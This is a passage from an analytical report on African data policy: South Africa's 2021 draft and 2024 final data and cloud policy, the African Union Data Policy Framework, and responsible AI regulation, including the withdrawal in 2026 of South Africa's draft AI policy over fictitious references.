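This is in tension with Razzano's enthusiasm for data flows. Open data is free to everyone, but a firm with its own data centre and a hundred analysts will get far more out of it than a two-person start-up in Soweto. If governments open their data before they have spread skills and computing power, they may mostly subsidise companies that are already ahead. Research ICT Africa wanted a national open data strategy to be the first priority, and that strategy would need the university funding at about the same time.

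Tax has a related weakness. The revenue goes into the general budget, so it reaches grant recipients only if Parliament chooses to spend it on them.

### The case for keeping data in the country

The government wanted more than tax revenue. It pointed out that foreign companies owned most of the country's cloud infrastructure and that much South African data was stored abroad. A police officer investigating fraud may wait months for records held in another jurisdiction, and would get a copy held in Johannesburg sooner. Other African states have similar concerns. Motolani Agbebi Peltola said in an interview for Oxford University that Nigeria justifies localisation by its trade deficit in information technology, and that some governments hope to reduce the risk of data colonisation. The African Union's *AU Data Policy Framework* aims to "preserve states' sovereignty and ownership".

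Localisation may also bring in investment. An essay on Afronomicslaw, a blog about African economic law, suggests that some South African policymakers saw localisation as a way to force companies to build where they otherwise would not. If control depends on infrastructure, as Razzano says, a government can reasonably want some of that infrastructure within reach of its own courts and engineers.

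However, a server's location reveals little about who controls it. A foreign company that stores data in Cape Town still holds the passwords and employs the analysts. The contractor that paid South Africa's grants collected recipients' data at local government facilities. Its sister companies allegedly used that data to sell things to the recipients, and localisation would not have stopped them. Adeleke warns that the extra costs of localisation are likely to fall hardest on small businesses, and Research ICT Africa expected local innovators to suffer in the same way. Both conclusions are plausible, but neither source measures the cost for South Africa.

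A narrow localisation rule is easier to defend. Adeleke proposes that African trade law prohibit data localisation except in cases such as sensitive personal data that needs protecting for national security. Governments could still require local storage where foreign access would be dangerous, without making every online shop pay for a second server.

### The final policy of 2024

Stella Ndabeni-Abrahams, the minister at the time, denied wanting to control how people used data, according to Engineering News' *Draft data, cloud policy not aimed at controlling data, says Ndabeni-Abrahams*. Her denial was hard to reconcile with a draft clause that began "To ensure ownership and control". Her department had received more than 17,000 submissions.

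The Department of Communications and Digital Technologies' *National Policy on Data and Cloud*, published on 31 May 2024, omits the property clause and the trusteeship. It also drops joint ownership of natural resource data, the compulsory local copy of citizens' data and the plan for a single data regulator. Only government data that bears on national security and sovereignty must stay on servers inside the country. Companies may store other data abroad, but they must process data collected in South Africa under South African law.

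The government also dropped its plan for a single state-owned data centre, Ndlovu (2024) reported in *State scraps plan for own cloud data centres*. The department said it could not easily afford to build and run such facilities, and that they might become "white elephants". Government bodies should now consider cloud services first, and the State Information Technology Agency will buy them from industry.

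The final policy is much closer to Razzano's position on ownership than the draft was. This does not show that her brief persuaded anyone, since the department received many submissions and had its own worries about cost. An opinion article in Business Report (2025) blames the change on lobbying by global cloud companies and argues that the state gave away its leverage to demand localisation. The article is right about the leverage, but it underrates the rule that data collected in the country remains subject to local law.

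The policy does less than the draft to give people control of their data. It defines portability as a data subject's right but does not create that right. Its only portability measure requires cloud providers to tell customers what moving their data would cost. The policy no longer proposes data trusts and now uses "Data Trust" to mean public confidence in privacy and security. It also drops the draft's discussion of how to tax digital companies.

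On redistribution, the department promises digital skills in schools and free connectivity for poor households. It also says that the private sector "shall make data available for development purposes", within data protection law, so that government, small firms and citizens can use it. This could shift more of the benefit than state ownership would have. But the department does not specify which companies must share, which data they must share or what happens if they refuse. Firms that have just learned what AI developers will pay for data also have a new reason to withhold it.

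The policy's formal status is also unclear. Under its text, Cabinet "shall" approve it, and Afriwise's *Data protection considerations in the National Policy on Data and Cloud, 2024* noted that this approval was still outstanding when the policy appeared. By October 2025, Business Report was treating it as the settled position and calling it legislation. It is a policy, and the department left government and regulators to write the detailed rules to put it into effect.

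## The African Union framework and responsible AI policy

South Africa's 2024 policy left most of the detailed rules for later. The African Union's earlier Data Policy Framework took a similar approach for the whole continent, describing good data policy and leaving governments to write the law. Research ICT Africa helped prepare the framework while Razzano was writing for the think tank, and parts of the framework closely resemble her arguments.

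### How the framework was made

In February 2020, the African Union's Executive Council asked the African Union Commission, the union's executive arm, to lead work on a continental data policy. The Commission brought in the think tank Research ICT Africa the following year. The think tank's project page, *African Union Data Policy Framework*, describes the job as technical assistance to a task team that the Commission had convened, with support from the German agency GIZ. The Commission also ran an online public consultation, and experts from member states commented on drafts. The Executive Council endorsed the framework in February 2022. It was released publicly on 28 July, according to King’ori, Quee and Dorwart in *The African Union’s Data Policy Framework*.

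The acknowledgements list two Commission officials and two dozen contributors from bodies such as the World Bank and the African Development Bank, but no Research ICT Africa staff. The WISER profile credits Razzano with contributing to the drafting but does not specify which parts. The citations are firmer evidence of her influence. The section on data governance twice cites a 2020 discussion paper for southern African parliamentarians that she wrote with seven colleagues, once to define data sovereignty and once on when personal data may leave a country.

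The framework is guidance, so states do not ratify it and a grant recipient could not sue her government for ignoring it. The African Union wants each state to pass a data protection law, set up an independent authority to enforce it, open up public data and ratify the binding Malabo Convention. The African Union accepts that poorer states will need longer for the expensive parts, such as broadband and data centres. Making a regulator independent costs much less, and it expects every state to do that whatever its level of development.

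### Consent and control

The framework initially takes a position close to Razzano's on the weakness of individual consent. An early chapter argues that "individualised notions of privacy" will not be enough to produce just outcomes, and that social and economic rights matter too. The framework's recommended rules for handling personal data are more conventional, starting with "consent and legitimacy" and followed by the usual limits on collection, purpose and use. A state that followed them exactly would have something like POPIA, with the same problem at the grant office.

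The African Union framework comes closest to Razzano's alternative in its treatment of data trusts. A trust would let people share their data without being solely responsible for checking that companies and agencies obey the law. Razzano criticises privacy self-management for leaving that responsibility with individuals. But the African Union also values trusts as a way to make mass data sharing easier where licences or open data would not work. A steward whose success depends on getting data shared may negotiate poorly for people who want to share less. The African Union only recommends that states explore data trusts.

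Razzano and the framework also differ over whose control of data comes first. Razzano is mainly concerned with the people the data describes. The framework's discussion of control starts with firms and governments, which need control of data to extract value from it, and rights for data subjects come last in a list of nine recommendations.

A proposal on intellectual property would do more for control in Razzano's sense. The African Union suggests that negotiators for the African Continental Free Trade Area, the continent's common market project, limit copyright in databases to a human compiler's original selection and arrangement. Intellectual property rights that give control of data would not apply to personal data. Under such a rule, the company behind the CEO SleepOut could have kept its copyright in the donor database but not used it to control the donors' details. The proposal would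 also narrow South African copyright, which can now cover computer-generated databases.

The framework supports data portability, which POPIA leaves out, and cites gig workers who want to change platforms as an example of who would benefit. It acknowledges that the gains for competition are not yet established and that one person's exported data can expose other people.

The framework recommends that states keep restrictions on data processing narrow enough not to obstruct low-risk processing, because training AI may increasingly depend on it. This would be in some tension with data justice, because somebody has to decide what counts as low risk, and the framework itself warns that data without names may become identifiable again as computing improves. A health department could release a million anonymous clinic records as low risk and be unable to get them back if patients became identifiable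 ten years later.

### Sovereignty without localisation

The chapter on data governance defines data sovereignty as the view that a state should protect and control data generated in or passing through its internet infrastructure. It treats localisation as only one possible means to that end, which a government should adopt only after weighing costs and benefits. This approach contrasts with South Africa's abandoned plan to make data national property, although the foreword's aim to preserve states' "sovereignty and ownership" sounds similar to that plan.

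The African Union lists several drawbacks of data localisation. Storing all data in one country, without copies elsewhere, leaves it more exposed to cyberattacks and foreign surveillance. Some states lack enough data centres to hold it, and compulsory duplicates are expensive for local companies. The security of data depends on rules and technical safeguards rather than on where the server is, so states that call localisation "sovereignty" may be practising protectionism. *AU Data Policy Framework contains 'nuanced views' of data sovereignty, localization* (2023), from IAPP, a professional association for privacy specialists, highlights the separation of sovereignty from localisation. The African Union wants governments that do localise to specify the type of data, as Nigeria has done for some financial records.

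This is very close to the position Research ICT Africa took against the South African draft. Yet the recommendations also use the phrase "national ownership", in a passage about choosing politically neutral partners and avoiding foreign interference. In development policy, the phrase usually means that a country directs its own programmes, which makes sense here and has nothing to do with owning data. But the framework does not explain this, so a minister could cite the foreword to support nationalising data, and a colleague could cite the data governance chapter to oppose it.

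### Regulators and the sharing of benefits

Razzano wants people to have better access to data protection authorities, and the African Union's recommendations would help. The African Union calls for authorities that are independent and properly funded, with penalties large enough to deter. It also recommends that they oversee access to information as well as privacy, as South Africa's Information Regulator already does. The 2021 South African draft proposed a single regulator reporting to a minister, which would have been hard to reconcile with these recommendations.

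The African Union also wants authorities to be responsible for data sovereignty. An authority would then have to defend the state's control of data while protecting people from that same state. These duties could conflict if, for example, a government decided to collect every grant recipient's face scan on its own servers.

The framework repeatedly calls for "equitable" sharing of benefits and, like Razzano's 2021 brief, proposes tax as one way to achieve it. But it warns that when African countries taxed mobile money transactions and the use of apps such as WhatsApp rather than wait for an international agreement, the taxes raised costs for users and slowed the spread of internet access, while the foreign platforms remained largely untaxed locally. A data tax can therefore take money from the people Razzano wants to help. The African Union recommends that states coordinate their taxes on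 digital services and use the revenue to drop the charges on users.

It also suggests a public data fund, which governments would set up with the private sector. The fund would build the systems needed to obtain transaction data from platforms, initially so that tax authorities could assess them, and keep the data in a regional commons. This would help overcome one obstacle to taxing platforms, their reluctance to share this data. The fund would not pay the people whose data it held.

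The clearest benefit-sharing rule is in a footnote on genetic data. The African Union wants digital genetic sequences to count as biological resources under the Convention on Biological Diversity, so that an identifiable group, the communities that look after plants and animals, can claim a share of what researchers gain from them. The data governance chapter has no similar rule for patients whose records help a company build a diagnostic product.

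### Whether the framework adds anything

In *African Union's data policy framework and data protection in Africa*, Kinfe Yilma, a law professor at Addis Ababa University, argues that the framework offers little that would advance data protection at any level. Yilma expects states to ignore it, as they ignored the Malabo Convention, because more progressive models are already available elsewhere.

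The framework's statement of scope in effect answers the complaint about its purpose, because the framework covers industrial, public and other non-personal data and was never meant to be only a data protection instrument. Its proposals on database copyright, tax and competition address matters that a privacy statute would normally leave out, and they bear on Razzano's concern with redistribution. But Yilma has a good case on data protection itself, since most of the recommended principles were already in POPIA.

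A wider scope also does not stop governments from ignoring the advice. Yilma's comparison with the Malabo Convention looks weaker now that the convention has taken effect, in 2023, and slow ratification of a treaty is little evidence of whether governments will follow advice.

Work at the continental level has continued slowly. Research ICT Africa helped the Commission prepare an implementation plan, with a tool for assessing each state's capacity, and expected the plan to go for endorsement before the end of 2022. In February 2024, the Executive Council endorsed further African Union guidelines on including data in digital trade. Three other instruments are still drafts. Panafrican News Agency's *AU begins talks on cross-border continental data sharing regulations* describes a workshop in Addis Ababa from 1 to 4 December, apparently in 2026, where experts met to finalise a framework on sharing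 and categorising data, another on cross-border data flows, and an open data strategy. The 2022 framework had recommended the first two.

The framework's effect on a country is hard to measure because a government could match much of the framework without having consulted it. South Africa, for example, had an independent regulator and a data protection law before 2022, and its 2024 cloud policy limits localisation much as the African Union advises.

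### Learning from existing law before writing AI law

African governments face a similar choice in AI policy between borrowing international principles and building on their own institutions. In *Responsible artificial intelligence in Africa*, Plantinga, Shilongo and colleagues (2024) argue for looking first at what governments already have. Razzano, one of the paper's six authors, helped write the original draft, while Paul Plantinga and Kristophina Shilongo designed the study, so its conclusions are joint. A Canadian grant to Research ICT Africa funded the work.

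They criticize "exceptionalism", the belief that AI is so unlike other technology that it needs its own rules and institutions. They think this belief can lead governments to duplicate work, give elites more influence and depend even more on consultants. They do not rule out special AI laws, but they want officials to find out first which existing rules could do the job.

The study covered twelve countries, ten of them in southern and eastern Africa, where the research partners worked: Botswana, Kenya, Malawi, Mauritius, Mozambique, Namibia, Rwanda, South Africa, Zambia and Zimbabwe. The researchers added Benin and Egypt to include west and north Africa. They took a list of policy areas from UNESCO's 2021 recommendation on the ethics of AI, then searched national laws, policies and government websites, mostly from 2018 to 2023, for words related to algorithms, automation and intelligence.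 They looked more closely at AI strategies and who helped to make them, human dignity and autonomy, and rules for particular sectors.

Much of what they found had little to do with AI when governments adopted it:

| Country | Existing rule or practice | What it might offer for AI |
|---|---|---|
| Botswana | An organisation answers for automated messages from a system it had programmed, unless it proves the system malfunctioned | A way to assign responsibility for what an AI system does |
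| Zambia | People can ask for human intervention and contest a decision based solely on automated processing | A route to challenge an AI decision |
| South Africa | A code of practice specifies approved models for predicting air pollution and the information authorities must receive | A precedent for approving and documenting models |
| Malawi | A World Bank-financed digital project publishes news of bids and awards and has a grievance procedure | Public scrutiny of AI contracts |
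| Namibia | Local committees manage conservation areas and see that members benefit | A model for community data committees that deal with technology companies |

The Namibian example, which Shilongo had proposed earlier, is the most relevant to Razzano's data trusts. A conservancy committee has statutory backing and answers to a defined community, which partly solves the problem of who would appoint a trustee. This arrangement would be harder to copy for grant recipients, who live all over the country and may have little in common apart from the grant.

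South African administrative justice legislation already entitles people to written reasons when an official decision has harmed their rights. The COVID-19 grant recipient who could not tell why a payment was missing might have used that right, whether a person or a computer had stopped the money. Her case shows that identifying an existing legal right is only a first step.

Plantinga and colleagues also found gaps in the limits that POPIA and several other countries' laws place on solely automated decisions. These limits do not cover other uses of personal data, or systems that use other kinds of data. The code of conduct for South Africa's credit bureaus, approved under POPIA, states that bureaus provide neither credit decisions nor the basis for them. If a bank has an employee sign off on a low credit score, the limits may therefore apply to neither the bureau nor the bank.

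The AI strategies had drawn mainly on officials, technology companies and finance. Several governments favoured regulatory sandboxes, in which firms test products under a regulator's supervision. The researchers warn that sandboxes can be closed and cosy, and may leave a regulator too attached to one company's business model. They also object to official language that makes AI sound human, such as an Egyptian category of uses headed "AI decides, human implements". This objection is somewhat dated, since AI systems have become much more autonomous since 2023. But the concern behind it still holds, because when a government describes a system as the decision-maker, the people who bought it can avoid blame more easily.

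They recommend that governments train officials to manage technology contracts, strengthen existing human rights bodies, and learn from sectors such as banking that have long managed the risks of models. Governments should also keep investing in ordinary data governance, even if AI attracts more attention. They should consider whether they need dedicated AI laws only after taking these steps.

The advice is sensible, but the study excluded court decisions and evidence of implementation, so it cannot show that the existing rules work. Botswana's law on automated messages, for example, may never have helped anyone. The country coverage is also uneven, and the findings include no example from Zimbabwe. The researchers acknowledge the regional bias and call for research inside the countries.

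### AI policy in late 2026

The African Union adopted its Continental Artificial Intelligence Strategy in July 2024 and proposed that states implement it between 2025 and 2030. Like the data framework, it depends on national governments to act. DLA Piper's *The Withdrawal of South Africa’s Draft Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026) names Egypt, Rwanda, Mauritius and Zambia among the few African countries with national AI policies.

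South Africa came close to joining them. Its Cabinet approved the Department of Communications and Digital Technologies' *Draft South Africa National Artificial Intelligence (AI) Policy* (2026) for public comment, and the draft appeared in the Government Gazette on 10 April with a two-month comment period. Within about two weeks, News24 discovered that several academic journals in the reference list did not exist. SAnews' *Minister announces withdrawal of draft AI Policy* (2026) reports that the minister, Solly Malatsi, withdrew the draft on 26 April and admitted that the failure had "compromised the integrity and credibility of the draft policy". ITWeb's *SA's draft AI policy officially retracted* (2026) reports that the draft was formally withdrawn in a gazette of 12 June and attributes the fictitious references to AI hallucination.

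The episode gives some support to the worry that policymaking capacity is weak. Officials wrote and Cabinet approved a policy on the responsible use of AI without anyone checking whether its sources were real. The fictitious references made it impossible to know what evidence the department had relied on, though they do not prove that the proposals were bad.

*South Africa's AI policy team is racing a 30 November deadline* (van Rooyen, 2026) reports that a replacement is due before Cabinet by March 2027, months later than the government had promised. Until then, a grant applicant who faces an automated identity check has to rely on POPIA and administrative law, which Plantinga and colleagues would have advised officials to start with in any case.

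South Africa's Parliament may legislate on AI before the national policy is finished. TechCentral's *Officials leave MPs in the dark on South Africa's AI policy* (2026) reports that a committee was weighing a proposal for a dedicated AI Act in November. The officials rewriting the policy told the committee they had no mandate to brief it on their work, so MPs had to consider a new law without knowing what the policy would contain. Under the current timetable, the public can comment only after the draft has gone to Cabinet.
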